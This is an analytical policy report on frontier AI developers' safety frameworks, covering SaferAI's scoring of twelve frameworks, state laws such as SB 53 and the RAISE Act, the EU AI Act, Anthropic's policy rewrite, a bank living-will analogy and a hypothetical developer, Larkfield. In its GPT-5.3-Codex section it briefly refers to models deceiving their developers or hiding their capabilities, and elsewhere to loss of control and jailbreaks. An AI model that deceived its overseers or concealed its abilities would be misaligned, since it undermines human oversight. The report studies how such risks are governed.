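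"Before each release, Larkfield will run the sixty-graduate exercise on the final model. If the group using the model scores more than 20 per cent higher, Larkfield will not release it until outside testers, given 200 hours, get past the biology filter in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. Larkfield will publish both results on the day of release."

Suppose the model group scores 25 per cent higher, and Larkfield releases the model with its old filter and a warning label. This clearly breaks the second promise, but nobody could show that it broke the first, because "may" lets Larkfield do nothing and Larkfield decides what is "significant". The last sentence of the second version matters as much as the numbers, because without it a reader could know what Larkfield should do but could not check whether it had done so.

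A specific commitment can still be lax. If Larkfield changed 20 per cent to 90, its promise would be just as specific but would protect almost nobody. A cautious company with a vague framework may also behave better than a careless one with a precise framework, but readers cannot tell from the text which kind of company wrote it.

Published frameworks contain both fixed and discretionary commitments. Naver commits to testing its models every three months, or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and xAI decides both whether the risks meet that standard and whether to shut the system down.

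### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI's December 2025 study is the most detailed attempt to measure what the published frameworks commit companies to. Its researchers scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model has become too dangerous or a safeguard too weak. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and how the company monitors them, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

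For each criterion, a framework received one of seven marks from 0 to 100 per cent. It got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 25 for limited information, 50 for decent information with important gaps, and 100 for meeting the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Only the framework counted, so a company got no credit for an excellent test that it described in a research paper but left out of its framework.

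One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it is willing to accept for each kind of danger. A description in words is enough. Meta scored 75 per cent because it listed the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gave figures for malicious use (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. The next criterion is whether the company states the same limit as a combination of severity and probability, and no company scored above 10 per cent.

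Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The table's last column shows what a framework would score if it combined the best answer any company gave to each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best of each combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
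| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

SaferAI calls risk analysis and evaluation the weakest group. The group's median is a point higher than that of risk identification, but ten of the twelve companies scored below 22 per cent and even the combined framework reaches only 39. This group also matters most for specificity. Most companies define their thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. None scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.

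The other groups have serious gaps too. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. Nine companies scored 0 on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. All twelve scored 0 on commitments to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, so a company could withhold an unwelcome report without violating its framework. The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent.

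The order at the top depends on the weights. Averaging only the three groups other than governance puts OpenAI first with about 33 per cent and lowers Anthropic to 29. G42, third overall, drops behind Meta and Google DeepMind. But no choice of weights would bring any company to 50 per cent, because none reached that score in any of the four groups.

### What the combined score means

A company that copied the best published practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Some of those practices come from companies few people would think of as leaders. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and commits to yearly external audits. Amazon scored highest on security measures, with nearly three pages of detail that includes specific encryption standards. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,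 Meta and xAI.

There are three reasons to discount the figure. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot because it does not expect to have to keep its promises soon. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so it is less surprising that G42 did well by SaferAI's criteria. Nobody has shown that one company could run all of these practices together.

Legislators drafting an international minimum could still draw on the 54 per cent of what SaferAI looks for that appears in at least one framework. They could take the yearly audit from G42 and the testing interval from Naver, and a developer would find it awkward to call either unthinkable when a competitor had already published the same commitment. The rest, nearly half, does not appear in any framework and would have to come from somewhere else.

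### Is aviation a fair comparison?

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural for a young field.

The comparison with other industries works well for governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had audit departments and risk officers who do not report to the people selling the product, and an AI company can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0. SaferAI's researchers suggest that this gap exists because companies have not adopted existing practices.

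It works less well for probabilities. An aircraft maker can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures over many flights. Larkfield has no such record of biological attacks, and might make up a probability if a law demanded one. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that risk analysis may need methods that do not exist yet. A low score on probabilities is therefore weak evidence of negligence, but good evidence that a reader cannot tell how much risk the company accepts.

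Another difficulty is that airlines show their detailed safety manuals mainly to regulators, whereas SaferAI scored what AI companies publish, so a careful airline might also score badly. SaferAI answers that it chose practices companies ought to document in public, which is reasonable for audits and decision-making but less so for security.

SaferAI's researchers state two further limits of their method. They scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so Larkfield's 90 per cent threshold would have earned the same mark as its 20 per cent one. They also could not see what companies do, so a developer's score would not change if it took precautions it never mentions or ignored the ones it promises.

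### Two other ways to assess a framework

METR's survey takes a simpler approach than SaferAI's. It lists nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and a schedule for testing, and records which frameworks contain them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven specialists in AI and its governance read a file of evidence on nine companies. Those who covered frameworks gave each company a letter grade based on their own judgment, without fixed weights. The table sets the results side by side. Its element counts come from the December 2025 version of METR's survey.

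| Company | Score from SaferAI | Elements present, of nine | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 9 | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 9 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 6 | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 5 | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 7 | Not graded |
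| Naver | 10% | 5 | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 4 | Not graded |

The three rankings are broadly similar. Anthropic and OpenAI come first in each, and Cohere comes last in both that include it. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, but SaferAI scored them only one point apart.

METR and SaferAI disagree about how good the frameworks are. Six companies have all nine of METR's elements, but SaferAI gave the same six between 18 and 34 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how little METR requires to count an element as present. METR lists xAI among the eleven companies that address the security of model weights, while SaferAI gave xAI 0 for its security measures because its framework mentions only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR also credits nine frameworks with a testing schedule, while SaferAI gave seven of the twelve 10 per cent or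 less for committing to regular tests, so at least four frameworks must be in both groups. Some of these probably promise to test "before deployment", which sets an occasion for testing but not an interval.

Under a law modelled on SB 53, a regulator who checked frameworks against its ten topics would be doing roughly what METR did, and would pass documents that SaferAI found nearly empty.

A quantitative threshold gives readers something to check only if the company also states what it will do when a model reaches it. xAI's emphasis on quantitative benchmarks should make its framework one of the most specific, but the index's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

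The Future of Life Institute's panel used indicators that SaferAI had developed and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, so agreement between their assessments does not fully confirm either one. The panel gave Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba each a D- even though they had no framework, partly because they had dedicated safety teams, while xAI got only a D for its published framework. If these reviewers are right, a weak framework is worth very little more than none.

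The index's reviewers and SaferAI's researchers used different methods but have much the same complaints, including that too few frameworks set numerical thresholds or give anyone independent the power to stop a release.

### Have the laws made frameworks more specific?

SaferAI's study is a good baseline because it covers documents that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It also shows how two companies changed their frameworks. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold at a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version compared the speed with "historical rates" and gave no multiple. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but the final version did not. SaferAI adds that Grok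 4's results on cyber tests had exceeded thresholds in the draft, and that the final version a month later left those thresholds out.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the new laws, covers harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion, while the company's voluntary policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for far larger disasters. The compliance document also sets thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation, but the Future of Life Institute's summary shows that these are still qualitative and that the document applies mainly to models released outside the company. Some internal uses "may" be covered, which is a weak commitment on one of the ten subjects SB 53 lists. Meta's framework of April 2026 adds loss of control and uses benchmark scores to classify cyber risk, but a reviewer objected that it leaves thresholds "undisclosed",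 so the public does not know exactly when Meta would act.

Comparing the two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's index is an unreliable way to measure the change. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) was published in the month before SB 53 took effect, and the 2026 edition kept its indicators for frameworks. But the panel has a new member, and reviewers can weight the indicators as they like. A bigger problem is that the 2026 evidence file lists OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and xAI's of August 2025, and leaves out the ones that both companies later wrote for regulators. For two of the five companies with a framework, the later grade therefore does not measure what the law changed.

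A better study would score every version of every framework against one fixed list, as SaferAI did, but with company names and dates removed so that the scorers could not guess whether a text was written before or after the law. It would need a comparison group, such as Naver and Magic, whose models probably fall below SB 53's compute threshold. Suppose covered companies' scores rose from 24 to 31 per cent while the others' rose from 13 to 17. The law could then explain at most about three of the seven points, because the others improved by four without it. With so few companies, a thorough rewrite of one framework could produce that difference, so the result would be weak evidence at best.

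The sensible dividing line for comparing frameworks before and after SB 53 is its signing in September 2025, because Anthropic and xAI released their compliance documents that December, before the law took effect. The earlier trend matters too. Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks were getting vaguer before the signing, and if the law only stopped that trend, a simple before-and-after comparison would miss its effect.

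The researchers would also have to decide which document to score, because leading developers now keep both a voluntary framework and a legally required one. The most informative method would be to list every firm commitment in a company's last framework before the law, then look for each one in the document that now binds the company. If the precise promises appear only in the voluntary document, the law has added text without making the company's obligations clearer.

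SaferAI is best placed to do this and, according to the Future of Life Institute, updated its ratings in July 2026, so some of the later scores may already exist. New York will soon provide another test. If the words "in detail" in its law have any effect, the frameworks of companies covered by both states should become noticeably more specific around January 2027.

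## Holding developers to their own documents

A precise promise protects the public only if the company faces consequences for breaking it. Under the three state laws, the developer writes its own rules and the state can fine it for breaking them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called a similar arrangement "enforced self-regulation", but in their version a regulator approves the company's rules before enforcing them. The state laws don't require that approval, so the company largely decides how much the state can enforce.

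### What a regulator can punish

Suppose Larkfield promises to test a model on sixty graduates but tests it on only fifteen. It has broken California law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it tests the model on all sixty and finds nothing, it has kept this duty, although the model later helps someone make a pathogen.

Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, for failing to report a critical safety incident, and for making a materially false or misleading statement. Penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

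The act does not define "per violation". If Larkfield releases three models after fifteen-person tests, a court might count three violations or treat the faulty practice as one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a resident or a rival company can do no more than complain. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for models built for the military.

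Gluck reports that New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which may matter more than the fines. A judge could order Larkfield to run the full test before selling the model any further. California's SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers or violations, though the state's attorney general might seek one under its general law on unfair business practices.

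Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds information the Commission has requested, or refuses it access to a model. A provider's breach of its own framework is not in itself grounds for a fine, but it would be good evidence of an infringement. A provider that fully followed a weak framework could also be fined.

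| Rules | Maximum fine | Other powers | Regular outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None for the attorney general in the act itself | None |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Court orders | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, according to METR | | Yearly audit of procedure from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requiring safeguards; restricting or recalling a model | AI Office can judge whether measures are adequate |

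The European percentage exceeds the fixed sum once a company's turnover passes €500 million. If Larkfield had annual revenue of 2 billion, in dollars or euros, the largest European fine would be 60 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A company of that size would worry more about the lawsuit and bad publicity than about the fine.

### Changing the rules

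A developer can change any promise in its framework that it finds inconvenient. California's SB 53 requires it to publish any "material" modification, with a justification, within 30 days, and New York has the same rule. Neither state requires the justification to be a good one, so a developer could cite cost. California's attorney general has no power to reject the change.

The rule does prevent a company from excusing a broken promise by deleting it afterwards. If Larkfield ran the fifteen-person test in May and amended its framework in June, the May test would still be a violation. But the act does not settle which version binds Larkfield in the weeks between adopting a change and publishing it. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, since the duties to comply and to publish concern the same document. Larkfield would reply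 that the act lets a change come first and its publication later.

### Does the law reward weak promises?

The main objection to this kind of regulation is that it rewards vague frameworks, since a company with fewer precise promises has fewer to break. Suppose Larkfield's framework has twenty promises that an outsider could check, and each year Larkfield has a 5 per cent chance of missing any one of them through bad planning or bad luck. It should expect about one violation a year. If it rewrites sixteen of the promises to apply only "where appropriate", it should expect one every five years. At California's maximum fine, the change would save Larkfield up to $800,000 a year in expected fines, which is little to a company with $2 billion in revenue. But multiplying the fine by ten to deter violations would also multiply the savings from vague drafting by ten, so larger fines alone cannot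 solve the problem.

Anthropic loosened a precise rule after breaching it, even though it faced no threat of fines. In an October 2024 review, included on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported how well it had followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk to be minimal. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

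Both changes may have been sensible. But if a company made the same three-day slip today in following a framework it had published under SB 53, it would arguably have broken the law, and its candid review would be the attorney general's best evidence. This gives companies less reason to publish such reviews and good reason to remove the number of days from their frameworks.

One reply to the objection is that developers wrote strict promises before any law existed, because they wanted to impress recruits, customers and governments, and those motives remain. Another is that the attorney general is unlikely to sue over three days, and a court would have to consider severity in any suit. These replies suggest that the law will not lead developers to strip the promises from their documents, but not that it will lead them to make stronger ones.

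In contract disputes, judges often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with frameworks, vague wording would protect developers less than lawyers suppose. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state. But courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, and a company can fairly ask for notice of what it must do. Nobody will know which principle prevails until a case reaches a judge.

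The ban on false statements also partly prevents developers from avoiding enforcement by moving bold promises into a voluntary document. It covers any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. If Larkfield's voluntary policy claimed that sixty graduates tested every model when only fifteen did, the company could be fined. But if Larkfield sincerely promised in January to stop development at a certain threshold and decided in June not to, its January statement would not have been false. The act also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

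The last reply is that a public rule is harder to abandon. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would ensure companies could not "quietly" drop their safety commitments as competition intensified, but two months later it publicly dropped its own best-known commitment.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this implied a pause if the measures were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

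Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

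The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The steps it will take regardless are fairly modest, such as keeping the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The old policy would have required, at a later stage, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, but this is now only a recommendation to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger its models pose. The goals are not "hard commitments", though the company undertakes to grade itself against them.

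Commentators disagreed over whether Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the rewrite as a matter of trust and as abandoning many earlier commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow similar rules. This is accurate, but it does not explain why so many readers had believed otherwise. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

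They also set out the company's three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge but use an escape clause to carry on, or drop the pledge and explain why. The second option would tempt it to understate the added risk. They prefer the third, since a promise that nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. That is reasonable advice to Anthropic but discouraging for a legislator, because SB 53 allows all three. It forbids only keeping the pledge in the framework and ignoring it.

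California's SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the rewrite, because the company had made its separate Frontier Compliance Framework the binding document under the law and the policy it rewrote was voluntary. Had the pledge been in the binding document, Anthropic would have needed to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It published both the same day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a stricter deadline than California's for the voluntary policy, requiring the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

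That version is the fourth revision in less than five months, and the revisions have strengthened some of the company's commitments and weakened others. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in appointing its directors, demand an external review of a Risk Report. In July it stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead.

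The July revision also clarified when AI counts as having dramatically accelerated AI research. One test is whether progress runs at twice the earlier rate. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed without AI tools, and the tools restored the old speed, AI would have doubled the pace of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is not that. Readers who disagree can at least find the change and the argument for it in the changelog, which a good amendment rule can ensure.

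### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy included escape clauses from the beginning. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

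Such a clause adds to what the state has to prove. If Larkfield promised its biology filter unconditionally, the attorney general would need to show only that the filter was off. If it promised the filter "unless a competitor releases a comparable model without one", the attorney general would also need to show that no competitor had. Other companies hold the evidence for that, and Larkfield would be the first to judge what counts as comparable. A single careless release anywhere in the world could allow every company with the same clause to lawfully turn off its filter.

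Anthropic's current policy reverses the direction. Under the old one, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and undertakes to raise them in certain circumstances. For its most powerful future models, it commits to delay development as needed in two cases:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
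- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In the middle case, several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The policy contains no commitment to delay in that case, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. This case looks the most likely. It also resembles the one Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the omission is deliberate.

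Outsiders could not easily enforce even the two commitments. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies and will have to use its judgment. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed about its rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, still describes its framework as imposing a duty to stop. In a 2026 policy statement that mentions GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required" by the Preparedness Framework. But that framework has not been OpenAI's main legal document since May 2026.

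### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first at the "High" level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Those safeguards protect against the model itself going wrong, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do.

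OpenAI answered that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It had no definitive way to measure the ability, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts.

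Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the field in completing tasks on its own. It added that OpenAI should have corrected any unclear wording before the release.

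OpenAI's position on the wording is weak, even if its staff always meant the sentence that way. OpenAI wrote the sentence, only it could have clarified it, and it did so in the same report that announced the model. If courts accept that sequence, a company can release a model first and interpret its framework afterwards. The safety report might itself count as a material modification of the framework, since it narrowed the cases in which the safeguards apply. OpenAI would then have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, which a clarification would not require. The evidence on autonomy is less clear, because each side relied on indirect measures of an ability that nobody can yet measure directly.

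Nolan reported in February that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public by early November 2026. The office may still be investigating, may have settled the question privately, or may never have looked into it. OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. If the same dispute arose now, The Midas Project would first have to show that the disputed promise is in that document.

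Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company need only choose a plan, describe it honestly, change it when necessary and not violate it. He has a point, but the case also shows that it can be hard to judge whether a company has met even these requirements. It is unclear whether the model needed the safeguards, and the people who could best answer that question work for OpenAI.

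In Europe, the AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider by letter without announcing it. No fine or formal finding against a frontier developer seems to be public. The Office may well have sent its first requests already, but outsiders would probably learn of them only through a leak, a company's statement or a decision.

### Who checks

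California does not inspect developers to check whether they follow their frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it. It must also give developers a confidential way to submit regular summaries of risk from internal use, but the act does not require anyone to read them. The attorney general can investigate but needs a reason to start, such as a complaint, a whistleblower's report or a newspaper story.

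The legislature considered a section on independent third-party audits but left it out of the final act. The section still appears in an outline of the bill in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), published about a month before the governor signed the act.

Some supporters of the law describe it more generously. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own practices and "empowers government bodies to verify" their claims. The statute does trust companies in this way, but the power to verify is mostly a power to sue, which is not much help to an office that does not know what happened. The report, published more than ten months after the law took effect, accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and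 lists the detail that frameworks should contain among the choices still open.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. METR's summary lists the conditions. The auditor must know frontier model safety, follow accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, though it can require that sensitive documents be read on the developer's premises and not copied. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend corrections and assess the company's internal controls.

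METR classes this as an audit of procedure. At Larkfield, the auditor would check that sixty graduates took part, that the markers did not know who had used the model, and that the chief executive signed the release decision. The auditor would have no mandate to object that a written exercise is a poor guide to laboratory work, or that the 20 per cent threshold is too high.

Even so, such an audit would catch a good deal. It would have found Anthropic's three-day delay without relying on the company to report it. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to decide whether the safeguards were part of the framework and, if so, record their absence as a deviation. But the auditor might do this a year after the release, and a cautious one might accept the developer's reading of an unclear sentence, so a vague framework would make the audit easier to pass.

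Anthropic already commits to something close to the Illinois rule, a third-party review about once a year that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It has also committed to have an outside reviewer read the unredacted Risk Report and publish a view of whether its reasoning holds up, normally within 30 days. The company must arrange this second review only when a report covers a model past its highest research threshold and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Williams and Freund object that in most cases the company is still "grading its own homework". They are right, but no American law requires even this limited outside review of a developer's reasoning.

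Only the EU, among the four regimes, lets an official find a framework inadequate even when the company has followed it. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require better safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. In principle, then, a developer gains little in the EU by promising less. This depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to disagree with a company about its own model.

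### Rejecting a bank's plan

For more than a decade, American bank regulators have judged the plans that banks write for their own failure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the financial system or needing public money. It publishes part of the plan and gives the rest to regulators in confidence.

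As with frameworks, the company knows its own business best, so it writes the plan. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then decide whether the plan is credible. If both find that it is not, the bank must submit a better one. If the new plan also falls short, the agencies can impose higher capital requirements or limit the bank's growth and activities, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business.

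The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In 2014 the FDIC found the plans of eleven banks not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so the legal consequences did not follow. In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They sent each bank a letter listing the deficiencies it had to correct by 1 October, and published redacted versions.

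Four of the five corrected their plans to the agencies' satisfaction. Wells Fargo did not, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank filed an acceptable revision.

This experience suggests that a regulator can judge frameworks before the science has settled, contrary to a common defence of SB 53. In 2012 there was no agreed standard for a credible living will. The agencies developed one by reading the plans, issuing guidance and explaining in writing what was wrong. A state agency with the same power could tell Larkfield in writing that its exercise tests planning but not laboratory skill, and give it six months to fix this. If Larkfield failed, the agency could bar it from releasing a more capable model until it complied. Developers would also have less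 reason to write vague frameworks, because the agency could reject them for vagueness.

Regulators judge a bank's living will, but it does not bind the bankruptcy court that would handle the bank's failure, so it may not be followed. When Credit Suisse neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of using the resolution plan they had prepared. California requires a company to follow its own framework, without any regulator judging it. An AI law could combine regulatory review with a binding commitment by letting a regulator reject a framework and requiring the company to follow the version the regulator accepts.

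Such a regulator would be hard to staff. Bank examiners work inside the largest banks all year, and they could draw on many earlier bank failures when judging the plans. An AI regulator would have fewer people and almost no past disasters to learn from. At first, it might sensibly reject frameworks only for being incomplete or impossible to check, and judge the level of their thresholds later.

Under the banking rule, a formal rejection also required two agencies to agree. In 2016 the FDIC alone found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and the Federal Reserve alone found the same of Morgan Stanley's, so both banks avoided a formal rejection. An international text that required several governments to agree before any of them could reject a framework would probably protect weak frameworks in the same way.

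## The common core of the existing rules, and the routes to making it international

Governments cannot judge one another's frameworks until they agree on what a framework should contain. The EU, California and New York already agree on much of it.

### The shortest shared duty

Under the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer of one of the most powerful models must write down how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results call for action, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights and who is responsible. It must follow that document and keep it up to date.

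The duty shared by all three sets of rules covers few companies and few risks. It applies only to developers above SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, and the risks common to all three are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Larkfield's page on biology would belong in the shared minimum, but a page on how its chatbot might sway an election would not, because only the EU Code lists manipulation and other risks to society.

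The shared duty also does not include full publication, which the EU Code does not require, or yearly audits, which only Illinois will require. The European version of the duty binds only companies that sign the Code.

The claim that governments already agree on the duty is therefore partly true. Those that have rules agree that a developer should have a framework and follow it, but they do not agree that the public should be able to read it.

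### One document for three regimes

OpenAI has tried to satisfy California and the EU with one document, its Frontier Governance Framework. This makes sense because the EU's Code asks for more on most subjects, so a document that meets it should cover nearly everything California requires companies to describe. New York's words "in detail" add little for a company whose framework already meets the Code.

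OpenAI's text seems to fall short of the Code in the two places described earlier. It has no tiers for manipulation, and GPT-6 Astra has already reached its highest cyber tier. No regulator has objected in public, but that is weak evidence of compliance because California does not review frameworks, the AI Office would probably raise a problem in private, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. One document can probably satisfy all three regimes, but only if the developer follows the strictest rule on every subject.

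Developers also have a legal reason to keep the European parts separate. Suppose Larkfield's single framework promises a yearly manipulation test, as a European regulator would like, and Larkfield skips it. California requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the attorney general could seek a fine over a risk that the California statute does not cover. Larkfield would answer that the statute defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, so the manipulation chapter is not part of it. Larkfield could avoid this dispute by putting that chapter in a document that only the AI Office sees.

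### Why the texts look alike

CSIS compared nine texts and counted publication as common to all of them because it accepted redacted or summarized versions. Eight of the nine, all but Anthropic's 2025 proposal, also require security measures, and seven, all but the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments, protect whistleblowers. A drafter who wanted a slightly longer minimum could start with these two duties.

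The existing rules agree less on which models and harms to cover. Michigan's bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing power if the developer had spent $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in mind. The European definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment, while the American texts count deaths, injuries and property damage on a large scale. The American bills no longer include duties to shut a model down or to hold back one that is too dangerous. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from the public, as it did in April 2026.

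CSIS argues that the rules are similar because the texts evolved together between 2023 and 2025, not because Europe exported its rules as it did with privacy law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the 10^26 threshold that most of the state bills use, and European negotiators treated it as a benchmark. Some of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code and the California expert report. Largely the same companies lobbied in each jurisdiction.

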